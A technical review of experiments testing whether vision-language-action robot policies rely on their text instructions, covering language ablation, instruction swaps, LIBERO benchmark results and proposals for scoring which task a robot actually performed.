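# Do robot policies follow their instructions? Tests that remove or change the instruction given to vision-language-action models

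## What do these tests change, and why might a robot not need its instruction?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in images from one or more cameras, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and usually the positions of the robot's joints and gripper. It outputs the next short stretch of movement, and the cycle repeats until the robot finishes or runs out of time. VLA policies are appealing because one network could do many jobs, with a person choosing among them by typing a sentence.

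Over the past year, several research groups have tested whether the instruction determines which task a robot performs. They keep the robot, the table and the objects the same and change only the text, by deleting it, scrambling it, or replacing it with a request for another task. The robot often still does the task that its trainers demonstrated in that scene. Researchers use "language ablation" to mean removing the text or changing it so that it no longer describes a task. They use "counterfactual instruction" or "swap" to mean a request for a different task that is also possible in the unchanged scene.

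A robot may not need its instruction because many of the scenes in which researchers train and score these policies have only one task, so the image alone determines what the robot should do next.

### Training and scoring

Training starts with demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera image and the movement at every time step, and someone attaches a sentence that names the task. The dataset is then a long list of triplets: an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, give the usual training objective, which is to adjust the policy π so as to minimise

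−E[ log π(a | v, ℓ) ]

The term in brackets is the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the action the human took, and E averages it over the dataset. The loss depends only on how well the policy predicts the human's movements, so if v alone predicts them just as well, a policy that ignores ℓ can reach the same loss as one that uses it.

Most current policies begin as a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of pictures and text. Developers then attach an "action expert", a component that turns the model's internal output into continuous movement. Xu and colleagues point out that no pretrained action expert exists, so this part is trained from scratch alongside the rest. The vision-language model may already be able to recognize a stove, but the policy has to learn from the robot data to connect the word "stove" with moving an arm towards one.

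Scoring usually happens in simulation. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines a task by a distribution of starting states and a goal predicate, a function that takes the state of the simulated world and returns 1 or 0. For the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the predicate checks whether the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. The simulator ends the episode once both hold. In this protocol, the policy gets 20 attempts at a task, each at most 600 steps long, and its score is the share that succeed.

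That check does not use the instruction. A robot that puts the bowl in the drawer because it always does so in this kitchen gets the same full score as one that puts it there but would have done something else if asked. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) points out that when the scene and the instruction suggest the same behaviour, success does not show whether the robot followed the instruction or guessed the task.

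### LIBERO and what its instructions add

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations for each. Liu and colleagues built it to study how well a robot that learns tasks one after another keeps and reuses what it learned earlier, not to test instruction following. They designed groups of tasks, called suites, that each vary one kind of knowledge. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks, which differ a great deal in how much the instruction adds to what the camera images show.

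In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share the same objects in the same positions, so the starting image looks much the same whether the robot has to put the bowl on the stove or in the drawer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes the instruction in LIBERO-Goal as the only cue to the task.

LIBERO-Object asks the robot to pick up a particular object and place it. Each task has a different target and its own arrangement of other objects, so a policy can identify the target from the layout. In LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls stand on the table, and the instruction identifies the right one by its location. But the starting placement also changes from task to task, so a policy that recognises the placement can choose the bowl that was picked up in training without using the instruction. Xie and Alanwar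 call the instruction in this suite redundant by construction. LIBERO-Long has ten tasks with several steps each, and here too each scene goes with a single task.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained the same learner on LIBERO-Long with real instructions and with bare labels such as "Task 5". It scored 0.50 for learning new tasks with the labels and 0.48 with the real instructions, and none of the differences among the four text encodings they tried was statistically significant. Their explanation was that the encoded sentence worked as a label, a bag of words that told the tasks apart. It is also possible that the policy needed no label at all. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because all four conditions gave each task its own text.

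### The entropy argument

Cover the sentence, show a colleague the first camera image, and ask which task the robot is about to do. Information theory measures the colleague's remaining uncertainty as the conditional entropy of the instruction given the image, in bits:

H(ℓ | v) = −Σ p(ℓ | v) log₂ p(ℓ | v)

The sum runs over the possible instructions, and the result is averaged over images. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the entropy is zero. *APT* (2026) gives the example of a visible drawer, where the instruction is very probably to open it or close it. If those are the only two options, the entropy is at most one bit, and it is close to zero when the image shows that the drawer is closed. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, the entropy is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits.

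Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use this quantity to bound what the sentence can contribute. The relevant measure is the mutual information between instruction and action given the image, which is the amount that one tells about the other beyond what the image already tells:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

When the scene determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so the instruction adds no information about the action. In general, the information it adds equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ). *APT* notes that the training loss approaches a floor of H(a | v, ℓ). For a policy without text, the floor is H(a | v). The best policy that ignores the instruction therefore has a loss at most H(ℓ | v) higher than the best policy that uses it. When H(ℓ | v) is zero, the two losses are equal, and a policy can score 100% without using the instruction.

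On LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, a policy that always does the same task flawlessly succeeds on one task in ten and scores 10%. Lian and colleagues tested this by training a policy on all four suites with the text masked throughout. It scored 9.8% on Goal, while the same network trained with text scored 97.4%. On the other three suites, the policy trained without text scored between 86.0% and 99.6%.

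When the entropy is zero, a policy that uses the instruction and a policy that ignores it fit the demonstrations equally well, so the training loss does not favor either one. Which policy training produces depends on other things, such as what the network could already do when training began. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that vanishing information prevents the model, in theory, from learning any dependence between action and instruction.

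Xu and colleagues instead emphasize the imbalance in the amount of data. A demonstration of 200 time steps contains 200 images, 200 movements and one sentence, and they argue that this pushes the policy towards visual cues. It may well do so, but the imbalance cannot be the full explanation. LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object both supply 50 demonstrations for each of ten sentences, so they are about equally imbalanced, yet the text-free policy fails on LIBERO-Goal and gets a nearly perfect score on LIBERO-Object. Whether the image predicts the sentence matters more than the number of images per sentence.

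The entropy also changes during an episode. At the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode, the image is compatible with all ten tasks. A second or two later, the arm is halfway to the stove and the image shows which task it is doing. The instruction matters most when the robot has to choose between tasks, and most recorded frames come after that point. This may help explain a result that Lian and colleagues report from two large collections of real robot data, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. A model trained on images alone reached an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with text. They call the two losses comparable and take this as a sign of shortcuts even in varied, real-world recordings. But 0.13 is about 60% higher than 0.08, so the text did help, and an average over all frames would understate how much it helps in the few frames where the robot has to choose.

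### The same argument as a product of two terms

Bayes' rule splits a policy into two factors:

P(action | image, text) ∝ P(action | image) × P(text | action, image)

Lian and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *When Vision Overrides Language*) all use this factorisation. P(action | image) is a prior over what robots tend to do in similar scenes. P(text | action, image) measures how well a movement fits the instruction. These papers say that a policy has a vision shortcut when it takes its actions from the prior alone.

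Suppose a table holds a soup tin and a milk carton, and the robot reached for the tin in every demonstration with this layout. The policy's prior might then put 98% on reaching for the tin and 2% on the carton (these numbers are invented). If the user asks for the carton, the text factor has to favour it by more than 49 to 1 before the carton becomes the likelier choice. In a LIBERO-Goal scene, where the prior spreads evenly over ten tasks, a mild preference for the requested task is enough.

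Fang and colleagues distinguish between all the tasks a scene allows and the usually much smaller set of tasks demonstrated in that scene. The policy learns to associate the scene with the demonstrated tasks, and this association interferes when it is asked to do anything else. This can happen even with objects the policy saw in training. *Encoded but Not in Control* notes that in LIBERO-Object, every object the robot could be asked for also appears in the training set. However, the policy has never seen the requested object as the target in that particular layout.

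### Older versions of the test

Language researchers often remove one input to see whether a system needs it. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or neither. They hid the premise. The task makes no sense without it, yet on six of ten datasets their classifier did better than always giving the most common answer. On the Stanford dataset, SNLI, it scored 69.0% against 34.3%. The creators of SNLI had asked crowdworkers to write one hypothesis for each label, and the workers' wording gave clues to the label. Researchers still use such baselines, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon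 and Bisk (2018) ran a similar test on simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings, replacing either the images or the text with zeros. In houses that the agent had not seen in training, a version with no images reached the target 22.1% of the time, and the full model 19.6%. The full model regained its lead when they changed the training procedure so that the agent learned from its own mistakes, so the result depended on the training procedure as well as the data. They recommended that researchers always remove each input in turn.

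Researchers then applied the ablation to agents that handle objects, to check that a dataset was sound. *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of household chores in simulated rooms, includes a No-Language model and concludes from the scores that both vision and language are necessary. The evidence for this was thin because even the basic full model rarely succeeded, which left little room for scores to fall without instructions. In familiar rooms, the full model completed 2.4% of validation tasks and the No-Language model completed none. In unfamiliar rooms, the two satisfied 6.8% and 6.5% of the individual goal conditions. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) gives stronger evidence. Its system turns a sentence such as "go to the left of the bottle" into a map that guides a robot arm. The system succeeded 69% of the time with language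 and 4% without, and the paper concludes that its dataset was unbiased and required language. The entropy argument predicts this drop, since each scene held two objects with several possible goals around each.

### What the evaluator types instead

Recent tests on VLA policies make a wider range of changes. The examples below assume a table with a bowl, a plate, a drawer and a stove, and a policy whose trainers demonstrated "put the bowl in the drawer" there.

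| Change to the text | Example | What a policy that follows instructions should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | an empty string | Stay still |
| Nonsense | "xq flarn dob" | Stay still |
| Random sentence | "The train leaves at noon" | Stay still |
| Noun replacement | "put the plate in the drawer" | Switch to the plate; if the new noun names nothing on the table, the request is infeasible |
| Swap to another feasible task | "put the bowl on the stove" | Put the bowl on the stove and leave the drawer alone |
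| Infeasible request | "put the kettle on the stove", with no kettle present | Decline to start |

Xie and Alanwar also degrade the instruction in steps, from the original sentence to a paraphrase, a sentence with missing words, content words alone, gibberish and finally an empty string. They keep the robot's starting state the same throughout.

The first three rows are a weaker test of whether a policy reads its instruction than they appear to be, because every training example comes with a task and the policy has never been shown what to do without one. In the factorisation, an empty string fits every movement equally well, so the text factor is flat and the prior alone determines the action. Even a policy that obeys every real instruction could then carry out the scene's usual task, and Xie and Alanwar found policies on LIBERO-Goal that did roughly this. Moving on a blank instruction is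 therefore not evidence that a robot ignores instructions. A user may still reasonably want the robot to stay still, and *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) studies that question separately.

A drop in success on a blank instruction is also hard to interpret. The policy may have needed the missing information, or it may have failed because the input was unlike any in its training. Paraphrases cannot distinguish a policy that is robust to rewording from one that ignores its instruction, as *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) observes. That paper instead gives the policy the instruction for another task from the same suite, while keeping the original task's scene, starting state and success check. If the robot still succeeds, it did not need its instruction.

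That design measures how much the policy relies on the text. To test whether the policy can carry out the new instruction, an evaluator has to change the success check as well. This test is harder to pass, since a robot may move toward the right object and then fail to grasp it. Both versions also require that the new task be possible in the scene. In LIBERO-Long, no task's instruction can be carried out in another task's scene, so swapping instructions always produces an infeasible request.

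It also matters when a test removes the instruction. Lian and colleagues masked it during training, which shows whether the benchmark can be solved without language. Most newer tests blank or change it after the policy has been trained, which shows how much that policy depends on it. A policy may fail without its instruction even if the benchmark it was trained on can be solved from images alone.

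## What happens to success when the instruction is removed or scrambled?

The simplest way to test a finished policy is to send it an empty instruction and score it on the task that its trainers demonstrated in the scene. Fang and colleagues did this on LIBERO with three released policies. OpenVLA-OFT has about 7 billion parameters and outputs movements directly. π0 has about 3 billion and uses flow matching, which refines random numbers into a movement over several steps. π0.5 is a later version of π0 that the company Physical Intelligence pretrained on a broader mix of robot and other data. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

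| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | none | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | none | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

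OpenVLA-OFT lost 28 points on average, and 22 of those come from Goal alone. On Object, its success rate fell from 98.4% to 98.2%, a difference of one attempt in 500. π0 lost between 69 and 92 points on every suite. Fang and colleagues write that all three policies keep high performance without language, which fairly describes OpenVLA-OFT outside Goal but not π0.

Goal is the one suite where all three policies fail. The 10% that a policy earns there by always doing the same task is also about the most that any policy without usable text can earn. Let qᵢ be the chance that a policy with no usable text completes task i during an episode. All ten Goal tasks start from nearly the same picture, so qᵢ is the same whichever task the evaluator has in mind. The suite score is then

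score = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₁₀) / 10

If the robot completes at most one task per episode, the ten chances add up to at most 1, so the score cannot exceed 10%. A robot could score higher by completing several tasks in one episode or by spotting small differences between the starting pictures, but the scores show little sign of either. By the same arithmetic, OpenVLA-OFT's score of 10.0% means it finished some Goal task in practically every attempt, while π0's 3.4% means it did so in about a third.

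The same ceiling means that none of the three policies could have scored 96% to 98% on Goal without using the instruction, at least to tell ten sentences apart. OpenVLA-OFT therefore uses its instruction on Goal, even though it does equally well without it on Object, so the Object result does not show that the policy ignores language in general.

### How exact these comparisons are

The normal-instruction rows need some caution. The same π0.5 scores of 98.8, 98.2, 98.0 and 92.4 also appear in *Encoded but Not in Control* and in a comparison table in *TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Separate runs are unlikely to match to the decimal on four suites, so the researchers probably took these figures from the developers and compared them with their own runs without text. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the released π0.5 checkpoint themselves for 500 episodes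 per suite and got 99.0, 99.4, 98.0 and 94.2. For π0 they got 95.4, 97.6, 96.0 and 85.6. A gap of a point or two between scores with and without text is therefore not meaningful, but most of the gaps in the table are far larger.

An empty instruction can also take more than one form. When Fang and colleagues trained text-free versions of these policies for a different purpose, they left the instruction blank in OpenVLA-OFT's usual prompt, so the network still received the fixed words of the prompt. For π0 and π0.5, they removed the language input entirely. If the test-time runs differed in the same way, that could explain part of the difference in results between OpenVLA-OFT and the other two. Testing both forms on each policy would make the comparison more reliable.

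### Does the loss fall on Goal or on Long?

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a blank-instruction test run some months earlier, and its account conflicts with the table above. The paper covers ten policies under seven kinds of disturbance, including a moved camera, dimmer light and a rewritten instruction. Rewriting the instruction did the second least damage. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5% with rewritten instructions, and to 37.2% when the robot arm started in an unfamiliar pose.

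Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for how the policy handled reworded instructions. It might understand the rewordings, pick out a few keywords, or make little use of the text. They thought keywords unlikely because some of their rewrites replaced them. For example, they changed "push the plate to the front of the stove" to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the cooking area. They then sent empty instructions on all four suites to test whether the policy used the text at all. They reported that OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object was largely unchanged and that only Long showed significant degradation. They attributed the loss on Long to tasks with many steps depending more on guidance from the instruction, and concluded that in practice the policy behaves like a vision-only policy.

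Fang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for OpenVLA-OFT, with 85.0% on Long and 10.0% on Goal. The two groups may have tested different checkpoints. Fang and colleagues used a version trained jointly on all four suites. Fei and colleagues list a jointly trained version as a separate variant, which implies that their main one was tuned on each suite separately. This could explain a difference on Long but not a high score on Goal, where a policy without usable text can reach at most 10%, however it was trained.

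Other results also suggest that removing the instruction hurts success on Goal. Lian and colleagues' policy, which never had text, scored 9.8% there, and the four policies that received random sentences, described below, scored between 4.0% and 12.0%. With rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 53.2% on Goal, against 80.5% on Spatial, 99.0% on Object and 87.0% on Long, according to the supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus*. The jointly trained variant scored 47.6% on Goal and above 88% on the other suites. These scores somewhat understate success, since the benchmark excludes test cases that all or most of its baseline policies solved, but if rewording the instruction hurts most on Goal, removing it probably hurts there too.

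Most likely, "long" was written by mistake where the result was for Goal, and the explanation about multi-step tasks was added to fit it. Either way, the claim that success fell only on Long cannot be right. The blank-instruction results give no good reason to think that long tasks make a policy attend more to its instruction.

OpenVLA-OFT scores 99.0% on Object when the instructions are reworded and 98.2% when they are blank. Since it hardly needs the text to succeed on Object, its score under rewording doesn't show that it understands different phrasings, so it helps to run a blank test beside a paraphrase test.

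Fei and colleagues also tested the policies with the instruction intact but the camera images replaced by black frames. Success fell to nearly zero for every policy they tried. When they blacked out only the outside camera and left the one on the robot's wrist working, three policies still had success rates of 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. Images mattered more than text, as expected, since a robot cannot grasp an object it cannot locate. By comparison, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 69.1% with images but no instruction.

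### Nonsense strings

Some tests replace the instruction with meaningless text instead of removing it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The robot moved almost exactly as before, grasped the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions.

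This demonstration covers one Object task, with no success rate given. On Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds just as often without text, and π0.5 still succeeds more than half the time. On a Goal scene, the same strings could not have produced the right task more than about one time in ten. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues describe policies as severely sensitive to small changes in wording, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction that contributes little. Both can be true of different policies and suites, but one robot picking up one bottle cannot show which is more common.

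### Random nouns and random sentences

*Encoded but Not in Control* reports the most complete results for scrambled text. It covers π0.5, NVIDIA's VLA policy GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, whose training also includes predicting future camera frames. All four ran on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. Each policy started from the same states in every condition, and only the text changed. Success always meant completing the original task.

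For the random-noun condition on LIBERO, the researchers replaced every instance of 45 object words, such as "bowl", "drawer" and "basket", with a noun drawn from a list of 99, which includes "cat", "volcano" and "umbrella". For the random-sentence condition, they replaced the whole instruction with a sentence made from one of ten templates, such as "Move the trophy towards the rusty volcano". Some templates give commands, and others describe a scene.

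Each cell below gives the success rate in percent with the original instruction, with random nouns, and with a random sentence.

| Benchmark | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
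| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
| RoboTwin, clean | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
| RoboTwin, randomized | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

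When random sentences replaced the instructions, all four policies fell to about the 10% ceiling on Goal or below it. Two scores were slightly above the ceiling, at 11.7% and 12.0%, but chance could explain the difference if each suite had the customary 500 episodes. On the other three suites, the policies still scored between 37.4% and 87.0%.

For π0.5, these results agree rather well with Fang and colleagues' runs without text. With no instruction, the model scored 68.2%, 56.6%, 10.2% and 71.6% on Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. With a random but fluent sentence about trophies, it scored 66.4%, 64.9%, 11.7% and 78.6%. The scores differ by less than nine points on every suite even though the inputs are very different, which makes it less likely that either set of scores is due to the particular string used.

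The four policies differ in where text matters. FastWAM kept 87.0% on Object and only 37.4% on Spatial, while LingBot-VA kept 49.2% on Object and 75.2% on Spatial. Lian and colleagues' text-free policy showed that both suites can be solved, or nearly solved, from images alone. How much a policy depends on text it does not need evidently varies with the network and its training. A result for one policy therefore does not carry over to another on the same suite, except on Goal.

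The random-noun scores are weaker evidence against language use than they appear, because the test leaves useful words in place. "Stove" is not among the 45 listed words, so "put the bowl on the stove" might become "put the cat on the stove", which still gives the location. "Turn on the stove" contains no listed noun and stays unchanged. Verbs and position words also remain, and "push" or "open" can be enough to identify one of the ten Goal tasks. π0.5 could therefore have scored 81.5% on Goal with random nouns by carefully using the remaining words.

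The list leaks in a similar way on Object. "Ketchup", "milk", "salad dressing" and "alphabet soup" are all missing from it, and in those tasks the only word that changes is "basket". The robot still receives the name of the thing it should pick up, and in every Object task that thing goes into the basket anyway. Spatial instructions keep words such as "next to" and "between". On these three suites, then, a high score with random nouns shows only that the policy tolerates some odd words in a familiar kind of sentence. (π0.5's apparent gain on Long, from 92.4% to 94.2%, is almost certainly nothing, since 94.2% is what Chen and colleagues measured for it with normal text.)

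The noun test is more thorough on RoboTwin, where the researchers replaced every object description in the benchmark's own records, including phrases of several words. π0.5 lost 12.5 points in the clean condition and 15.2 in the randomized one, compared with at most two points from random nouns on LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long suites. Gaps in the LIBERO word list may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks.

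The randomized condition varies the background, clutter, lighting, table height and camera position. When given random sentences, every policy lost a larger share of its success there than in the clean condition. FastWAM, for example, lost 44.5% of its original success in clean scenes and 57.7% in randomized ones. Perhaps a policy relies more on the text when the picture is harder to recognise, or two unfamiliar inputs may do more damage together than either does alone. These runs cannot separate the two explanations. The policies still completed between 38.8% and 59.6% of RoboTwin attempts with a sentence unrelated to the task.

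### Policies that never had text

All of the tests so far removed the instruction from policies trained with it. Lian and colleagues' policy, which was trained and tested without instructions, failed only on Goal.

Xie and colleagues provide a second case with TurboVLA, which, unlike most VLA policies, has no large language model. A small text encoder, BERT, processes the instruction, and a separate network processes the images. The two exchange information through six layers of cross-attention, in which each part of one input draws on the relevant parts of the other. A small decoder then uses the result and the robot's joint positions to produce a sequence of movements. The full network has 0.2 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues trained one copy on all four LIBERO suites and tested it 50 times on each of the 40 tasks.

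TurboVLA succeeded on 97.6% of attempts with text instructions and 68.5% without them. It succeeded on 96.6% when a list of values, learned separately for each task, replaced the sentence. This list identifies the task without describing it.

The task-number result is the more informative of the two. A policy with forty codes cannot take a new request, because a forty-first task has no code, and it cannot connect the word "stove" to the stove. Yet it comes within one point of the policy that reads English, a gap of about two standard errors on 2,000 attempts, which is borderline. An average of 97% on LIBERO therefore does not show that a policy understands instructions, because it may only be telling forty fixed sentences apart. Liu and colleagues' result with bare labels also supported this conclusion, but they had no policy without any label for comparison.

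The 68.5% fills that gap if Xie and colleagues trained the text-free version without text. The 29-point drop is then the amount of LIBERO success that depends on having some label. If Goal fell to its ceiling of 10%, the other three suites averaged 88%, which fits the 86.0% to 99.6% of Lian and colleagues' policy. But if Xie and colleagues only blanked the text of a finished policy, the 68.5% belongs with the test-time results, where it is close to OpenVLA-OFT's 69.1%. The average is consistent with both possibilities. The 96.6% is not ambiguous in this way, because a learned number has to be part of training.

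In a paper about making policies faster, Chen and colleagues found that weakening a policy's conditioning signals lowers its success on LIBERO, and that letting the policy refine its movement over more steps does not restore it. They treat the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions together as conditioning signals, so the result is weak evidence about the instruction alone. It would also be evidence of what LIBERO requires only for versions trained with the weaker signals.

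### Why the two tests can disagree

The disagreement is clearest on Object. Lian and colleagues' text-free policy was nearly perfect there, so the pictures contain everything the robot needs. Yet removing the instruction cut π0's success rate from 98.8% to 26.8%.

One possible reason is that π0 had learned to identify the target from the instruction even though it could have used the layout, since training favours neither source. If so, a large drop is a good sign, because it means the policy was using the instruction. Results on the Spatial scenes give this explanation some support. When Fang and colleagues asked for a different object in those scenes, π0 reached for it more often than the other two policies did, and it also lost the most success on Spatial without text.

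The other possibility is that the policy fails because the input is unlike any in its training data. Three findings suggest that this explains a good part of the drops.

In the Object scenes, Fang and colleagues found that π0 completed the original task in 45.0% of attempts when the instruction named a different object and 26.8% when there was no instruction. For π0.5, the rates were 66.8% and 56.6%. Both policies completed the original task more often with the wrong instruction than with none, presumably because the wrong instruction still resembled those in training. If the policies had been relying on the instruction to find the target, naming the wrong target should have hurt at least as much as giving no instruction.

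GR00T N1.7 kept 96.6% on Spatial when random nouns such as "cat" and "volcano" replaced the listed objects, but only 53.2% when a random sentence replaced the whole instruction. Some of that gap comes from the position words that the noun test leaves in, and some probably comes from the familiar sentence frame, which begins by asking the robot to pick something up.

*Encoded but Not in Control* also measures how much changing the text shifts the movements the network predicts for the same camera image. Random sentences generally shifted them more than a request for another object on the table did. A policy that responded to the meaning of its instruction would change its movements most when asked for a different object, and would have no particular reason to change them for an unrelated sentence about a rusty lamp.

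Some of the drop may still come from reliance on the text, and that share probably differs between policies, so the size of a drop is a poor measure of how much a policy uses its instruction. Without text, π0 averages 18.5% success and OpenVLA-OFT averages 69.1%, but this does not show that π0 follows instructions better. The missing text may only disrupt π0 more.

Randomly blanking the instruction during training would make an empty string familiar at test time, but it also changes the policy being tested. When Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5, as part of a method meant to strengthen the effect of the text, the resulting policy followed instructions much worse. Their results also hint that removing the text from a finished policy is a poor substitute for training one on images alone. They used both approaches to estimate what a robot would do from sight only, and the separately trained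 network generally worked better. They describe its estimate as cleaner because language never entered its training.

A policy that trains on Goal without text sees the same opening picture followed by ten different movements. Chen and colleagues derive what a flow-matching policy learns in this case. If x₁ is the movement and c is everything the policy receives, the best single-step prediction from pure noise is the average movement, E[x₁ | c]. Its expected squared error is the spread of the possible movements around that average, Tr Cov(x₁ | c). The spread is small and the average is close to what a human would do when c contains a usable instruction, but when c is only the Goal scene, the average of the ten movements can be a reach towards none of the objects. Refining the movement over several steps lets the policy settle on one of the ten tasks, and its score can then approach 10%.

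A policy trained with instructions never faced this ambiguity, because the instruction always specified the task. Its behavior when given an empty string depends on how the network happens to process that string, which the training loss does not control. OpenVLA-OFT apparently defaulted to one of the Goal tasks nearly every time, while π0 mostly completed none. An evaluator could not have predicted either outcome from the demonstrations.

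Unchanged success is easier to interpret than a drop, though it shows less than researchers sometimes claim. OpenVLA-OFT scores 98.2% on Object with no text, so there is no drop that confusion could explain. The policy did not need the instruction for those tasks in those layouts, but it might still follow an instruction that asked for something else. Removing the text doesn't test this, because a blank instruction can't conflict with what the policy sees.

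## How can an evaluator tell which task the robot performed?

Suppose an evaluator asks a robot to put the bowl on the stove, in a scene where every demonstration put the bowl in the drawer, and the check for the stove task never returns 1. The robot may have put the bowl in the drawer, dropped it on the way to the stove, or moved its arm without touching anything. All three episodes score zero, but only the first clearly shows the robot doing something other than what the evaluator asked for.

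Researchers tell such episodes apart by recording what the robot did as well as whether it succeeded. Some check which task the robot completed, and others check which object the gripper reached for. The two checks can give different results for the same episode.

### Checking every task after every step

A simulator can check the goal predicate of every task in the scene, not only the requested one. Xie and Alanwar scored LIBERO-Goal this way, and *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* describes a fuller version. The simulator loads a starting state, lets the objects settle for ten steps, and then evaluates all ten predicates after every step, for up to 300 steps. No predicate was true after settling, so the robot caused any that became true later. The first predicate to become true identifies the task the robot performed.

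The protocol also defines success more strictly than usual. An episode counts as a success only if the first task the robot completes is the one for which LIBERO made the starting state. If that task is to put the bowl in the drawer, LIBERO's own check would count the episode as a success even if the robot switched on the stove first.

Every episode then falls into one of four categories:

- Completion: the robot completed one of the scene's tasks.
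- Attempt: it completed none, but its gripper touched an object or a fixture such as the stove. Contact with the table does not count.
- Non-contact motion: it completed nothing and touched nothing, but the gripper moved at least 5 cm.
- Non-start: it completed nothing and touched nothing, and the gripper stayed within 5 cm of where it began.

The any-task completion rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes any task, whether or not the instruction asked for it. It distinguishes a robot that has stopped working from one that is doing a different task. With an empty instruction, π0.5 had a success rate of only 9.0% but an any-task completion rate of 94.0%. The 5 cm limit matters too, because a robot can move without touching anything. When the instruction was "do something", the SmolVLA policy touched nothing in 153 of 200 episodes, but the arm's largest displacement in those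 episodes had a median of 42 cm.

A predicate recognises only the task it was written for. Outside LIBERO-Goal, a scene usually comes with only one predicate, so an evaluator has to write more to find out what else the robot did. Predicates also do not detect partly completed tasks. In one set of swapped-instruction episodes, Xie and Alanwar found that π0.5 completed the requested task in 28% and neither that task nor the usual one in 42%. The predicates do not show what the robot was trying to do in that 42%.

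Labeling each run by the first task completed favors quick tasks, such as turning a knob, over slower ones, such as moving a bottle to a rack. It also mislabels a run if the robot knocks another object into place on its way to the requested one. The evaluator could spot such cases by recording every predicate that became true, in order.

### A table of instructed and performed tasks

Once the evaluator knows which task the robot performed in each episode, the results fit in a table with one row per instruction. The numbers below are invented. A scene allows three tasks, A, B and C, and the evaluator runs 20 episodes with each instruction.

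| Instruction | Robot did A | Robot did B | Robot did C | Robot completed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do A" | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Do B" | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| "Do C" | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If A is the training task, the usual test covers only the top row and gives a success rate of 90%. Scoring all three instructions gives 18 + 3 + 4 = 25 successes in 60 episodes, or 42%. The robot completed one of the tasks in 90% of episodes whatever the instruction. In 29 of the 35 failures, it did A when the instruction named another task.

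Even 42% overstates how much the instruction matters, because 18 of the 25 successes come from requests for the task that the robot does most of the time anyway. A robot that always did A, with the same 90% reliability, would score 30%. To take the habit out of the score, the evaluator can compare how often the robot does a task when asked for it with how often it does that task when asked for something else:

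effect of the instruction on t = P(does t | told t) − P(does t | told another task)

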